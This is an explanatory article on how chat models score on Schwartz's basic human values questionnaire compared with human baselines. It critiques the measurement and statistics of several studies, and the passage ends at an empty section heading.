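# Which human values language models rank highest and lowest by default

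## Schwartz's ten values, how they are measured, and how people rank them

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to give them questionnaires written for people, including some about values, the broad goals that a person treats as important in life. Some of this work uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which sorts values into ten kinds, including universalism, self-direction, tradition and power.

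Some of these studies report that models prefer universalism and self-direction to power and tradition. For instance, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, found that four chatbots all gave universalism and self-direction more weight than people do, and achievement, power and security less. "The tilt" is a convenient name for this preference, but it can mean either how models rank the values or how their answers differ from people's. People who fill in the same questionnaire also put power last and tradition low, so a model that does the same may not differ from them.

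### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz defines a value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in life. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives the values from three requirements of human survival: the biological needs of the organism, coordination between people, and the welfare of groups. Because everyone faces these requirements, Schwartz expects people in every culture to recognise the values, even if they rank them differently.

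Schwartz's original 1992 theory had ten values. Twenty years later, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same range of motivations into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. They split six of the original ten into two or three narrower values each, and added humility and face.

| Higher-order values | Basic value and its goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism: understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern (equality and justice for all); tolerance (acceptance of people unlike oneself); nature (preserving the environment) |
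| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people one often meets | Caring (devotion to members of one's own group); dependability (being a trustworthy member of it) |
| Border of self-transcendence and conservation | (none) | Humility (recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things) |
| Conservation | Conformity: restraint from acts that upset others or violate social norms | Interpersonal (not upsetting or harming others); rules (obeying laws and formal obligations) |
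| Conservation | Tradition: respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conservation | Security: safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and self | Societal (the wider society); personal (one's immediate surroundings) |
| Border of conservation and self-enhancement | (none) | Face (keeping one's public image, avoiding humiliation) |
| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Dominance (control over people); resources (control over material and social resources) |
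| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success through competence, by social standards | Achievement |
| Border of self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Thought (freedom to form one's own ideas); action (freedom to determine what one does) |

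Other psychologists had listed values before, but Schwartz added a rule for how they relate to each other. The values form a circle on which each blends into the next, like colours on a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into four, ten or 19 sections as their work requires. Neighbouring values can be served by the same action, so a trip to an unfamiliar country may satisfy both stimulation and hedonism. Values on opposite sides conflict, because an action that serves one usually hinders the other.

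Two oppositions organise the circle. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, so universalism sits across from power and achievement. Openness to change is opposite conservation, so self-direction sits across from conformity, tradition and security. Schwartz (2022) lists the conflict between power and universalism as one that people experience almost everywhere.

Researchers also divide the circle into growth values, which include universalism and self-direction, and self-protection values, which include power and tradition. Ranking universalism and self-direction high and power and tradition low is therefore a coherent pattern under the theory. Ranking both universalism and power at the top would fit the theory much less well.

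The circle has good support among human respondents. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) used answers from 53,472 people to plot the 19 values, placing values close together if they rise and fall together across respondents. The pooled plot reproduced the predicted order with no reversals. The fit was looser within individual groups. All 49 matched the pooled plot on its first dimension and 40 matched on its second, where three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) clearly failed to match.

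### The questionnaire and its scoring

Those answers came from the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR. It has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values, and each item describes in one sentence what a person finds important. Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Two steps of the scale express unlikeness and four express likeness, because people tend to find most values desirable and need more options on that side to distinguish between them. The items don't use the word "values". Schwartz and Cieciuch reason that people may never have put their values into words but find it natural to compare themselves with someone else.

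One item for self-direction-thought reads "It is important to him to form his views independently", and one for hedonism reads "It is important to her to have a good time". (The questionnaire has male and female versions.) An item for societal security describes someone who wants a strong state that can defend its citizens. The three items for power-dominance describe a person who wants people to do what she says, wants the power to make them do what she wants, and wants to be the one telling others what to do. These are fairly blunt descriptions of commanding others, so a respondent could reject all three and still care about leadership or influence.

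The exact wording therefore matters when interpreting a model's low score for power. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to six language models. The power-dominance items in their appendix are about wanting admiration, taking charge of situations and seeking positions of influence, which do not match the content Schwartz and Cieciuch report for the same value.

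Raw ratings mix up two things: what a respondent finds important, and how generously the respondent uses the scale. Researchers remove the second by centring:

centred score of a value = (mean of its three items) − (mean of all 57 items)

Suppose a respondent's 57 ratings average 4.2. She rates the universalism-concern items 6, 5 and 6, a mean of 5.67, and subtracting 4.2 gives a centred score of +1.47. She rates the tradition items 4, 4 and 4, for a centred score of −0.20, and the power-dominance items 3, 2 and 2, for a centred score of −1.87. A second respondent who rated every item exactly one point lower would have the same priorities and get the same three centred scores.

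A negative score is easy to misread. The respondent in this example called the traditional person "moderately like me" three times, and her tradition score is below zero only because she rated most of the other portraits as even more like her. As Nezlek (2025) explains in *Rethinking vegetarianism*, a negative score means only that a value is less important to a person than their values are on average. Centring removes the absolute level of the ratings, which some analyses need, so the scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which kinds of analysis should use centred scores and which should not.

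Centring also makes each value's score depend on the ratings of the other values, which affects every comparison between models and people. A value's centred score is m − M, where m is the mean of its three items and M is the mean of all 57 items. Because every value has three items, M is also the average of the 19 m's, so the 19 centred scores must add up to zero and nobody can score high on every value. If a respondent lowers the ratings of one value by d points, M falls by d/19, and the centred score of each of the other 18 values rises by d/19 even though its own ratings have not changed.

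The effect is large when a respondent strongly rejects some values. Suppose a respondent marks 1 on the six items that concern power and 5 on every other item. The overall mean is then (51 × 5 + 6 × 1)/57, or 4.58. Subtracting it gives the two power values a score of −3.58 and the other 17 values a score of +0.42. The respondent has only expressed a preference against power, yet 17 values score above zero. The power ratings shift those 17 scores by the same amount, so they don't affect the order among them, but they do affect how far each score is from an outside standard.

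When researchers score the PVQ-RR for the ten original values, the scores add up to only roughly zero because universalism has nine items, tradition has three, and humility and face are left out.

### How people rank the values

Schwartz and Cieciuch computed the average centred score for each value in each of their 49 groups and reported the median of the 49 averages. Rozen and colleagues took these medians as their human benchmark. Rounded to two decimals, from the most important value to the least, they are:

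| Value | Centred score | Value | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence-caring | 0.79 | Face | 0.05 |
| Benevolence-dependability | 0.73 | Universalism-nature | −0.10 |
| Self-direction-action | 0.60 | Stimulation | −0.11 |
| Self-direction-thought | 0.58 | Conformity-interpersonal | −0.16 |
| Universalism-concern | 0.50 | Humility | −0.20 |
| Universalism-tolerance | 0.37 | Conformity-rules | −0.26 |
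| Societal security | 0.32 | Tradition | −0.72 |
| Personal security | 0.28 | Power-resources | −1.33 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | Power-dominance | −1.40 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | | |

Human rankings already show much of the tilt. People put self-direction near the top, tradition third from the bottom, and both kinds of power last, well below everything else. An earlier comparison of 62 countries, which used a different questionnaire, found a similar order, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and tradition and power at the bottom. Universalism is the only value in the tilt whose position among people is less clear. Averaging the medians of the narrower values gives rough figures for the ten basic ones. Universalism (0.26) comes fourth, after benevolence (0.76), self-direction (0.59) and, narrowly, security (0.30), because concern for nature lowers its average.

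So the tilt can mean how a model ranks values or how its scores differ from people's, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A model that rates self-direction above tradition and puts power last ranks them in the usual human order. To differ from people, it would have to score universalism well above 0.26, for example, or power well below −1.4. The ranking and the difference can even favor opposite values. A model with self-direction at 0.40 and tradition at −0.30 ranks self-direction higher, as people do, but gives it less priority than people do and gives tradition more.

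The second reading is complicated by the scores summing to zero, because rejecting one value raises the scores on the others. The imaginary respondent who rejected power and rated everything else alike scored 0.42 on universalism-tolerance, above the human median of 0.37, despite rating tolerance above only power. The same respondent scored more than a point higher on tradition than people did.

Schwartz and Cieciuch offered these baseline figures as a sense of what to expect and warned that presenting them as norms "would be misleading". Most of the samples were convenience samples, made up of people researchers could easily reach. Each group counts once, so 226 Romanians count as much as 6,867 Americans. Each of the 19 medians comes from whichever group was in the middle for that value, which is why they add up to 0.23 rather than zero and why the profile may not match any actual population.

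Comparing averages also assumes scalar invariance, meaning that two groups with the same underlying priority would give the same ratings. The PVQ-RR failed this test across the 49 groups. For three of the four higher-order values, it passed a weaker test, which supports the claim that a value has the same meaning from group to group. Self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, came close to passing only after the researchers adjusted their statistical model. The values that chatbots supposedly reject are thus the ones whose meaning varies most among people. Comparing people's averages with those of chatbots is hardly more reliable than comparing averages between groups of people, such as Finns and Ghanaians.

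Some values are also measured more reliably than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when a value's items rise and fall together. Alpha averaged 0.84 for the four higher-order values, but only 0.65 for self-direction-thought, 0.60 for achievement and 0.47 for humility. A small gap on one of the narrow values therefore deserves little weight.

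Of the 19 values, tradition varied most across groups, with the middle half scoring it between −0.94 and −0.33, compared with 0.56 to 0.89 for benevolence-caring. Even so, cultures agree much more on which values rank lowest than on which rank highest. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 9,590 Chinese respondents, who ranked societal security first, self-direction-thought ninth and universalism-tolerance tenth. Tradition was still only sixteenth, and both power values were last in every age group and for both sexes.

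Whether a model looks anti-traditional can depend on the comparison group. In Nezlek's American study, the 540 adults who were not vegetarians gave tradition an average score of −0.10. His American respondents were about 50 years old on average, compared with 34 in the international data. A model scoring −0.70 on tradition would almost exactly match the international baseline but fall far below the American average.

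### Other questionnaires, and what the scores predict

Three older instruments by Schwartz are still in use. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". Respondents first pick the most and least important, then rate the rest from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 use portraits, like the PVQ-RR, but most of their portraits have two sentences. The PVQ-21, a short form for the European Social Survey, separates only seven of the ten values cleanly, so researchers have to merge some neighbouring values. In Schwartz's own comparison, the average reliability of the ten values is 0.77 with the PVQ-RR, 0.64 with the PVQ-40, 0.61 with the Value Survey and 0.57 with the PVQ-21.

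The two-sentence format can affect ratings. One achievement portrait that Nezlek quotes describes a man who considers success very important and also likes to impress other people. A person or a language model may well accept the first half and dislike the second, and the single rating does not show which half decided it. Two studies may report different results for achievement simply because they used different questionnaires.

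Value scores are more useful if they are related to what people do. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) tested seven value measures on 271 psychology students in Cardiff and found four too unreliable to use. Of the other three, the PVQ-RR best predicted prosocial behaviour, mental health and pro-environmental behaviour, and in almost all cases it explained differences that the other two had missed. The sample was narrow (212 of the 236 students in the final analysis were women), and values and behaviour were measured in the same online survey, so the study links value scores to what students reported about themselves, not to observed behaviour.

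Nezlek compared the values of vegetarians and other respondents in three samples, one American and two Polish. Vegetarians gave less weight to benevolence and security, and more to stimulation, achievement and power, so the reputation of a habit can be a poor guide to the values of people who have it. Stated values still carry some information about how people behave, but the questionnaire doesn't guarantee that the same is true of language models.

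### Putting the questions to a language model

The first stage of training a language model produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. A base model does not reliably answer questions, and may respond to a questionnaire item by writing another one. Developers then apply alignment tuning, which is further training on example answers or on preferences between answers, to shape the behaviour of the assistant that users meet. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues point out that each company does this according to its own priorities, without a common standard. When a user enters text, called the prompt, the model computes probabilities for what could come next at every step, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among the possibilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable continuation,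 so repeated runs are nearly identical. At higher temperatures it sometimes takes less probable ones, so the ratings vary from run to run.

A model's default profile is its set of centred scores when the prompt assigns it no role, persona or value. Rozen and colleagues used a basic prompt of this kind, at temperatures 0 and 0.7. They presented all 57 items together and asked the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much each described person "is like you", without giving reasons. The answers did not reproduce the circular arrangement of values found in humans. The word "you" is part of the difficulty, because a model has no family, religion or bank account, yet it has to rate how closely it resembles a man who wants to be wealthy. A score of 1 may reflect the assistant character that tuning produced, a typical person in the training text, or the answer a polite respondent would give.

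## The study of four chatbots that reported the tilt

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues avoided the problem with "you" by asking chatbots about their creators' wishes. They told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style when interacting with people. The model then rated how well each PVQ-RR portrait matched the personality its creators wanted, on the usual six-point scale. The researchers reasoned that language models have no values of their own, so they needed a prompt that would get the models to answer as if they did.

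In August 2023, the researchers tested Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The companies have since replaced all four models, so the results may not hold for current chatbots. The researchers used the commercial versions with default settings and acknowledge that they could not separate the models from the filters that companies add to block problematic content.

Each model completed the questionnaire ten times, each time in a separate browser tab, which gave 40 questionnaires in total. The researchers centred the ratings and compared each model's average for each value with the median across the 49 cultural groups.

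There is some doubt about exactly which items the models were given. The paper quotes two sample items, and both have two sentences rather than one, like most portraits in the older versions of the questionnaire. The examples may have come from an older version even if the models were given the right one.

### How the models differed from people

| Value | Models' scores compared with the human median |
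|---|---|
| Universalism | Higher in all four |
| Self-direction | Higher in Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4, but not in GPT-3.5 |
| Achievement, face and power | Lower in all four |
| Security | Lower in Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4; GPT-3.5 was an exception for societal security |
| Benevolence and conformity | Higher in some models and lower in others |

Where the paper describes all four models as agreeing, only three differed significantly from the human median, and the fourth came close to significance.

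The abstract is looser still, extending the findings on self-direction and security to all the models. The paper's results include two exceptions, both from GPT-3.5, so the correct figure for self-direction is three of four. The abstract of the preprint, *The Invisible Embedded “Values” Within Large Language Models* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2023), did not include the claim about all models.

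To decide which differences were significant, the researchers used a one-sample t test. It divides the gap between a model and the human median by the uncertainty in the model's average:

t = (average of the ten runs − human median) ÷ (standard deviation of the ten runs ÷ √10)

After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers counted a t of at least 2.53 in either direction as significant. Because the standard deviation is in the denominator of t, a model that answers almost identically across runs can get a large t from a small gap. Suppose a model averages 0.85 on benevolence-caring, where the human median is 0.79, and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. Its t is 3.8, so it counts as different from people, even though 0.85 is within the range of the middle half of the 49 groups, 0.56 to 0.89. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same gap would give a t of only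 0.4. The article's main chart colours each value by its t, so a deep colour may mean a large gap or very consistent answers.

Ten runs of one model are also closer to one person filling in the questionnaire ten times than to ten respondents. Forty runs per model would roughly double each t-statistic without adding information about other models or about people. The test can show that GPT-4's typical answer to this prompt differs from the human median, but the difference may still be small compared with the differences between human groups.

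Centring may also explain part of the universalism result. All four models scored low on face, achievement and power, which counts as two of the 19 values. If a model rated those four values one point lower than a person did and rated the rest the same, its centred score for universalism would be 4/19, or 0.21, higher than the person's.

This probably doesn't explain the whole result. It would raise benevolence and conformity by the same amount, but some models scored below people on those values, while all four scored above people on universalism. It is therefore plausible that these models really do emphasize universalism, but the t values don't show how strong that emphasis was or where each model ranked universalism among its own values.

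### Self-direction against tradition

The paper's written results leave out whether the models scored above or below people on tradition; those scores appear only in the chart and an appendix. The discussion, however, lists self-direction against tradition as one of the two most striking differences between models and people, along with universalism against power. The main evidence it describes for self-direction "over tradition" is a single dilemma.

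After seeing the questionnaire results, the researchers wrote two scenarios from mental health care, each with two options that represented opposing values. One set universalism against power, and the other set self-direction against tradition. Each model answered each scenario ten times. All 40 answers to the first favoured universalism, and all 40 to the second favoured self-direction. The researchers regard this as evidence of predictive validity, meaning that the questionnaire scores predict how a model answers other questions.

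The eighty-out-of-eighty result comes from only two scenarios. Since every model gave the same answer each time, the repetitions mainly show that the models were consistent, not whether they would favour self-direction in a different story about tradition. A model might choose a patient's independence over a family custom in one case and the custom in another, depending on what is at stake.

The answers are also a weak test of whether the scores predict choices, because every model chose self-direction ten times out of ten. That includes GPT-3.5, the only model that did not score above people on self-direction. Because the answers didn't vary, they can't show whether a higher score makes the choice more likely.

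The researchers did not put the dilemmas to people either. In the human baseline, self-direction scores about 1.3 points higher than tradition, and universalism about 1.6 points higher than power. Going by those scores, a typical person would probably choose the same options as the models. The dilemmas are therefore evidence that these models ranked self-direction above tradition, at least in one setting, but not that the models differ from people.

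The models may have favoured self-direction because of the clinical setting. Professional guidance on therapy strongly emphasises patients' autonomy, and the models had probably learned from a lot of text about it. Their answers could reflect what they had learned about good practice in therapy rather than a general preference for self-direction over tradition.

### What the prompt asked for

The human respondents compared the portraits with themselves, while the models compared them with a personality that a company wanted. An equivalent for people would be asking hotel staff what personality their employer wanted them to show guests. Most would presumably rate wanting to command others low and tolerance high, whatever they valued in private. Anyone would expect low power scores for a product designed to help its users.

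A model could also answer this question from what it had learned about its developer. Companies publish descriptions of the assistants they want to build, and Hadar-Shoval and colleagues mention the well-known aim of making models "helpful, honest, harmless". A model could use this phrase to work out suitable ratings for itself, just as it could for a competitor's chatbot.

The paper counts the directness of the prompt as a strength. It says the prompt has high face validity, meaning that it plainly asks about what it is supposed to measure, and reasonably describes it as asking what values guided the model's programmers. But in its discussion, the paper makes a much stronger claim. It treats the answers as evidence of a "value-like structure" at the core of the models that influences their output, though it adds that the models don't actually possess human values.

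They also offer two defences of the measurement. The first is that they ran each model another ten times with a slightly reworded prompt and got highly consistent answers, which makes it less likely that the results depended on a particular phrase. However, the changes to words and sentence structure were minor, so the check doesn't show what would happen if the prompt asked a different question, such as how much each portrait is "like you". They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not assess whether the profiles would hold if the prompt changed, and they call for studies of subtle rewording.

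The second defence answers the objection that a model able to adopt almost any personality on request may have no profile of its own. The paper compares such a model to a person who can guess how someone from another culture would fill in a questionnaire and still have values of their own. The comparison is fair in that the ability to play a role doesn't rule out a stable default. But the prompt in this study asked the models for just such a guess about someone else's wishes, so the answers may reflect role-play, and a model's default profile might look different.

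### Reliability and the circle of values

The study presents several statistics as evidence that the questionnaire works on language models. The first is Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.74 for tradition, 0.87 for conformity and above 0.92 for the other eight values. All but tradition were above 0.77, the average for people on the same ten values.

The researchers calculated alpha from all 40 runs together, so differences between the four models can raise it. Imagine that two models average 3 on each of three items and the other two average 5. Within each model, the ratings vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a higher rating on one item says nothing about the ratings on the other two. Alpha for any one model would then be about zero. For the pooled runs it is

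alpha = kb ÷ (w + kb)

where k is the number of items, b is the variance between the models' averages and w is the variance within a model. Here k is 3, b is 1 and w is 0.25, so alpha is 3/3.25, or 0.92. The items look highly reliable only because some models rate all three higher than others do.

The researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the combinations of values that best separate the models. On the best combination, the variation between models was about 11 times the variation within them. The researchers reasonably conclude that each model had a distinct profile, but such large differences would also push up a pooled alpha. Calculating a separate alpha for each model would avoid this problem.

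The study also split each model's runs into two halves and compared them, finding an intraclass correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). It describes the score in this test as the mean of the 57 items, and the published intervals fit a comparison of 20 pairs of runs. The test therefore seems to compare each run's average rating, which centring removes. If so, the result shows how consistently the models used the scale but reveals little about how consistent their priorities were.

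Another test, confirmatory factor analysis, checks whether the items for a value behave as if they all measure one thing. In this study, a value passed if its relative chi-square, a measure of misfit, was below 5 and two indices of fit were above 0.90. Only conformity, security, tradition and self-direction passed. Universalism fell short on both indices (0.87 and 0.80), and power fell short on one (0.85). The calculation for benevolence did not reach a solution, and achievement, hedonism and stimulation had too few items to test for fit.

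Hadar-Shoval and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as acceptable for nine of the ten values, partly because the items for the three untestable values were strongly related to each other. Their preprint used a stricter chi-square limit of 2.5, which the published figures for universalism (3.7) and power (3.4) would also have exceeded. These two values, which show some of the clearest differences between the chatbots and people, are among those with the weakest support in this test.

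The study also correlated the ten values across the 40 runs and reports a pattern similar to Schwartz's circle. Consistent with the circle, conformity and tradition rose together (0.62), and security fell as self-direction rose (−0.59). But power and achievement, which are neighbours on the circle, were almost unrelated (−0.07), and the neighbours self-direction and stimulation moved in opposite directions (−0.47). There was also little support for the two conflicts used in the dilemmas. The correlation between universalism and power was only −0.31, and self-direction and tradition had a slightly positive correlation (0.11). Because the 40 runs come from just four models, a single unusual model could produce several of these correlations, so both the matches and the mismatches are weak evidence.

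Even a close match to the circle would not show that a model holds values. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) recovered the structure of values that human ratings produce by processing embeddings of the PVQ-RR items. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that language models use to represent the meaning of text. The wording of the items therefore already contains much of the circle, and a model could reproduce it by giving similar ratings to items with similar meanings.

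### The concern about advice to patients

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues did the study because they expected people to use chatbots in mental health care, where a therapist's values can affect treatment. They cite research on therapists in India whose values, such as acceptance, shaped how they approached their clients. They worry that a chatbot that strongly favoured universalism over power might accept whatever a patient wants when a clinician would insist on a therapeutic goal. If it also favoured self-direction over tradition, it might focus on the patient's independence and pay too little attention to family and community.

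The authors worry most about patients from conservative cultures, who might become distressed when a chatbot's advice, based on Western liberal values, conflicts with their own beliefs. They think fluent writing makes this more likely, because patients may take the advice as neutral and expert. Patients can ask a human therapist about the therapist's values before deciding whether to continue, but the authors argue that companies disclose too little about alignment tuning for patients to give similarly informed consent to a chatbot's influence.

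The researchers call for more openness from developers, more diverse teams and testing in different cultures. They also want companies to standardise how they align their models, partly because the four profiles differed so much. This is hard to reconcile with their fear that chatbots will spread a single set of values. A common standard could make every chatbot give similar advice, while differences between models leave patients some choice. They hope a standard would include many cultural outlooks, but they don't explain how one model should choose between them when a patient's wishes conflict with the family's.

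The reasoning about benevolence is weaker. The study describes the failed factor analysis for this value as concerning, because compassion is central to many therapies, but accepts that the small sample may have caused the failure. A factor analysis that fails on 40 questionnaires is not evidence that a chatbot lacks compassion or gives uncaring advice.

The study included no patients or real consultations, so the harm to patients remains a hypothesis. It also had no comparison with human therapists, many of whom may emphasise autonomy just as much. The researchers acknowledge that others still need to test whether the profiles affect recommendations in practice, and the same group later studied ethical decisions in primary care. In a useful test, patients from traditional backgrounds would describe their families, beliefs and problems, and researchers would compare the chatbot's advice with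 that of therapists who know the patients' culture. A model that favours self-direction in a short scenario with two options might give quite different advice to a patient who explains that she wants to respect her parents' wishes.

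## Which parts of the tilt appear in later questionnaire studies

Researchers have put questions about values to more than a hundred models besides those four chatbots. When they used Schwartz's portraits with chat models, power was almost always lower than among people, and universalism was higher. Self-direction was usually higher too, though the amount varied widely, and tradition was mostly about as low as among people. The pattern did not appear in models built to classify text, or in a large study that used different questions.

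Most of this evidence comes from four studies. Rozen and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to six chat models. Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025) gave it to popular chatbots in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Research*. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) used it on six models that classify text rather than hold conversations. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and opinions, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

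| Study | Models | Instrument | High values | Low or inconsistent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozen and colleagues, answering under a name | GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 and two Gemma 2 models | PVQ-RR | Universalism, self-direction, benevolence | Power lowest in all six; tradition, face and conformity often low |
| Rozen and colleagues, no name or role | GPT-4 | PVQ-RR | Conformity-rules (first of 19) | Benevolence-caring (18th of 19) |
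| Loewen-Colón and colleagues | Chatbots including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini | PVQ-RR | Universalism and other prosocial values | Benevolence, self-direction and rule-following differed between models |
| Pellert and colleagues | Six English text classifiers | PVQ-RR | Hedonism and stimulation in one model, achievement in another | Most values in most models |
| Zhang and colleagues | 106 models, 22 of them profiled individually | 242 World Values Survey questions | Stimulation first in 11 of the 22; self-direction in the top three of 12 | Power in the top three of one model, tradition in none |

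### Six chat models compared with people

Rozen and colleagues had each model fill in the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts, and published the average scores for two of the prompts. One, called value anchoring, told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value. The other told it to answer as someone with a particular title and surname, such as "Ms. Nguyen". The researchers drew 300 names, 60 from each of five ethnic groups. Answering as a named person is still playing a role, so the answers are not strictly a default profile, but a name reveals much less about a person's priorities than a stated value does.

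The scores below are averages of the narrower values for the name prompt at temperature 0. The figures after Llama and Gemma are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| | Universalism | Self-direction | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.26 | 0.59 | −0.72 | −1.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −2.71 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.53 | 1.34 | −0.88 | −3.04 |
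| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 1.01 | −2.01 | −2.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.93 | −0.82 | −1.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 1.85 | −0.99 | −2.56 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.86 | 1.35 | −0.80 | −2.35 |

All six models scored 0.56 to 1.67 points below people on power and 0.38 to 1.28 points above them on universalism. At temperature 0.7, the averages for five models stayed broadly similar, but Gemini 1.0 Pro's power score rose to −1.24, slightly above the human figure. Across both temperatures, the models scored below people on power in 11 of 12 sets of answers and above them on universalism in all 12.

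Blunt wording probably doesn't explain the low scores for power. The power-dominance items printed in the study's appendix are milder than Schwartz's. If the models saw those items, every model ranked power-dominance last or second to last at temperature 0 despite the milder wording.

Self-direction, like universalism, was above the human level in all 12 sets in this study. The size of the difference was much less consistent, ranging from 0.07 in GPT-4 to 1.26 in Gemma 2 9B. The result is also less consistent across studies. GPT-3.5 did not score above people on self-direction in the four-chatbot study, and Loewen-Colón and colleagues list self-direction among the values on which chatbots differ.

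The evidence for low tradition is weaker. Tradition was below the human level in nine of the 12 sets, often by very little. At temperature 0, four of the six models had tradition scores within the range of the middle half of the 49 cultural groups (−0.94 to −0.33), and only Llama 3.1 8B was far outside it. In the other five models, tradition ranked 15th or 16th out of 19, slightly higher than its 17th place among people, because face or a form of conformity ranked below it.

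All six models ranked universalism near the top of the ten basic values and scored it above the human level. Gemini 1.0 Pro ranked it first, though only narrowly, Llama 3.1 8B ranked it second, and the other four ranked it third, behind self-direction and benevolence. People ranked it fourth.

Rozen and colleagues checked the human baseline by comparing its ranking with one from representative samples in the European Social Survey. The correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. This supports using the general order as a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence for the exact scores.

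### GPT-4's gap from people

When GPT-4 answers under a name, the gap on power is more than three times the gap on universalism, and part of the universalism gap comes from the power ratings.

Suppose GPT-4 had rated every other value as people do and had lowered only the two power values, by D points in total. Centring would then raise each of the other 17 scores by D/19, and the two power scores would together fall by D − 2D/19, which is 17D/19. In the published figures, GPT-4's two power scores are together 2.69 points below people's. D is therefore about 3.0, and the rise in each of the other values is

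2.69 ÷ 17 = 0.16

Subtracting 0.16 from each difference gives an estimate of how GPT-4 would compare with people without this side effect. (The differences use unrounded averages.)

| Value | People | GPT-4 | Difference | Difference without the side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.26 | 0.63 | +0.38 | +0.22 |
| Self-direction | 0.59 | 0.66 | +0.07 | −0.09 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
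| Power | −1.37 | −2.71 | −1.34 | −1.50 |

Low power accounts for about two-fifths of the universalism gap and more than all of the self-direction gap. Most of the remaining universalism gap comes from concern for nature, which scores 0.58 in GPT-4 and −0.10 among people. Almost no difference remains for universalism-concern, which covers equality and justice.

The same calculation for the other five models leaves universalism well above the human level in each, and self-direction above it by 0.27 to 1.12 points. Rejecting power had raised the models' tradition scores, and without that effect all six would score below people on tradition, though GPT-4 by only 0.06. Low tradition may therefore be a little more common than the raw scores suggest, but in most of the models the difference from people is still small compared with the differences between human groups.

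The published figures contain a small error. Centred scores should add up to zero, but GPT-4's 19 scores at temperature 0 add up to 0.42, or about 0.02 per value, which is more than rounding can explain. At temperature 0.7 the scores add up to zero, and the averages are nearly the same as at temperature 0: 0.60 for universalism, 0.65 for self-direction, −0.59 for tradition and −2.70 for power.

A different problem with GPT-4's high scores is that the rating scale probably capped them. Six values all score 0.66: both kinds of benevolence, both kinds of self-direction, and universalism's concern and tolerance. Averages over 300 names are unlikely to match this closely unless GPT-4 gave almost the same rating to all 18 items for these values every time. That rating was most likely 6, the top of the scale. If so, the overall mean was 5.34, and no value could have scored above 0.66 (6 − 5.34).

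A ceiling like this would distort the comparison with people. Benevolence-caring scores 0.79 among people, so GPT-4 appears to care less about it, even though it may have given every benevolence item the highest possible rating. The tie also makes it impossible to tell whether GPT-4 prefers universalism-tolerance to self-direction. If the top ratings were 6, GPT-4's average rating was about 4.7 for tradition, close to "like me", and about 2.6 for power, between "not like me" and "a little like me". The negative score for tradition would then not mean that GPT-4 rejected it. If the shared rating was 5, there was no ceiling, but the six values were still tied.

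Rozen and colleagues summarise the agreement between models and people with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. For GPT-4 answering under a name at temperature 0, allowing for the ties, ρ is about 0.91. GPT-4's power score is roughly twice as far below zero as the human score, but this doesn't lower ρ at all, because both rankings have the two power values in the last two places. The study found correlations above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, so the models often put the values in a human order. A high rank correlation is compatible with large differences in the scores.

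GPT-4 ranked the values quite differently when the prompt gave it no name. It put conformity-rules first and benevolence-caring 18th, while people put benevolence-caring first and conformity-rules 16th. Rozen and colleagues suspect that these answers reflect artefacts of the training data, partly because the models were inconsistent on items that measure the same value. However, only the prompt without a name fits the definition of a default profile. The scores in the worked example may instead reflect GPT-4's prediction of how a person called Ms. Nguyen would answer.

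### Other chatbots and models that classify text

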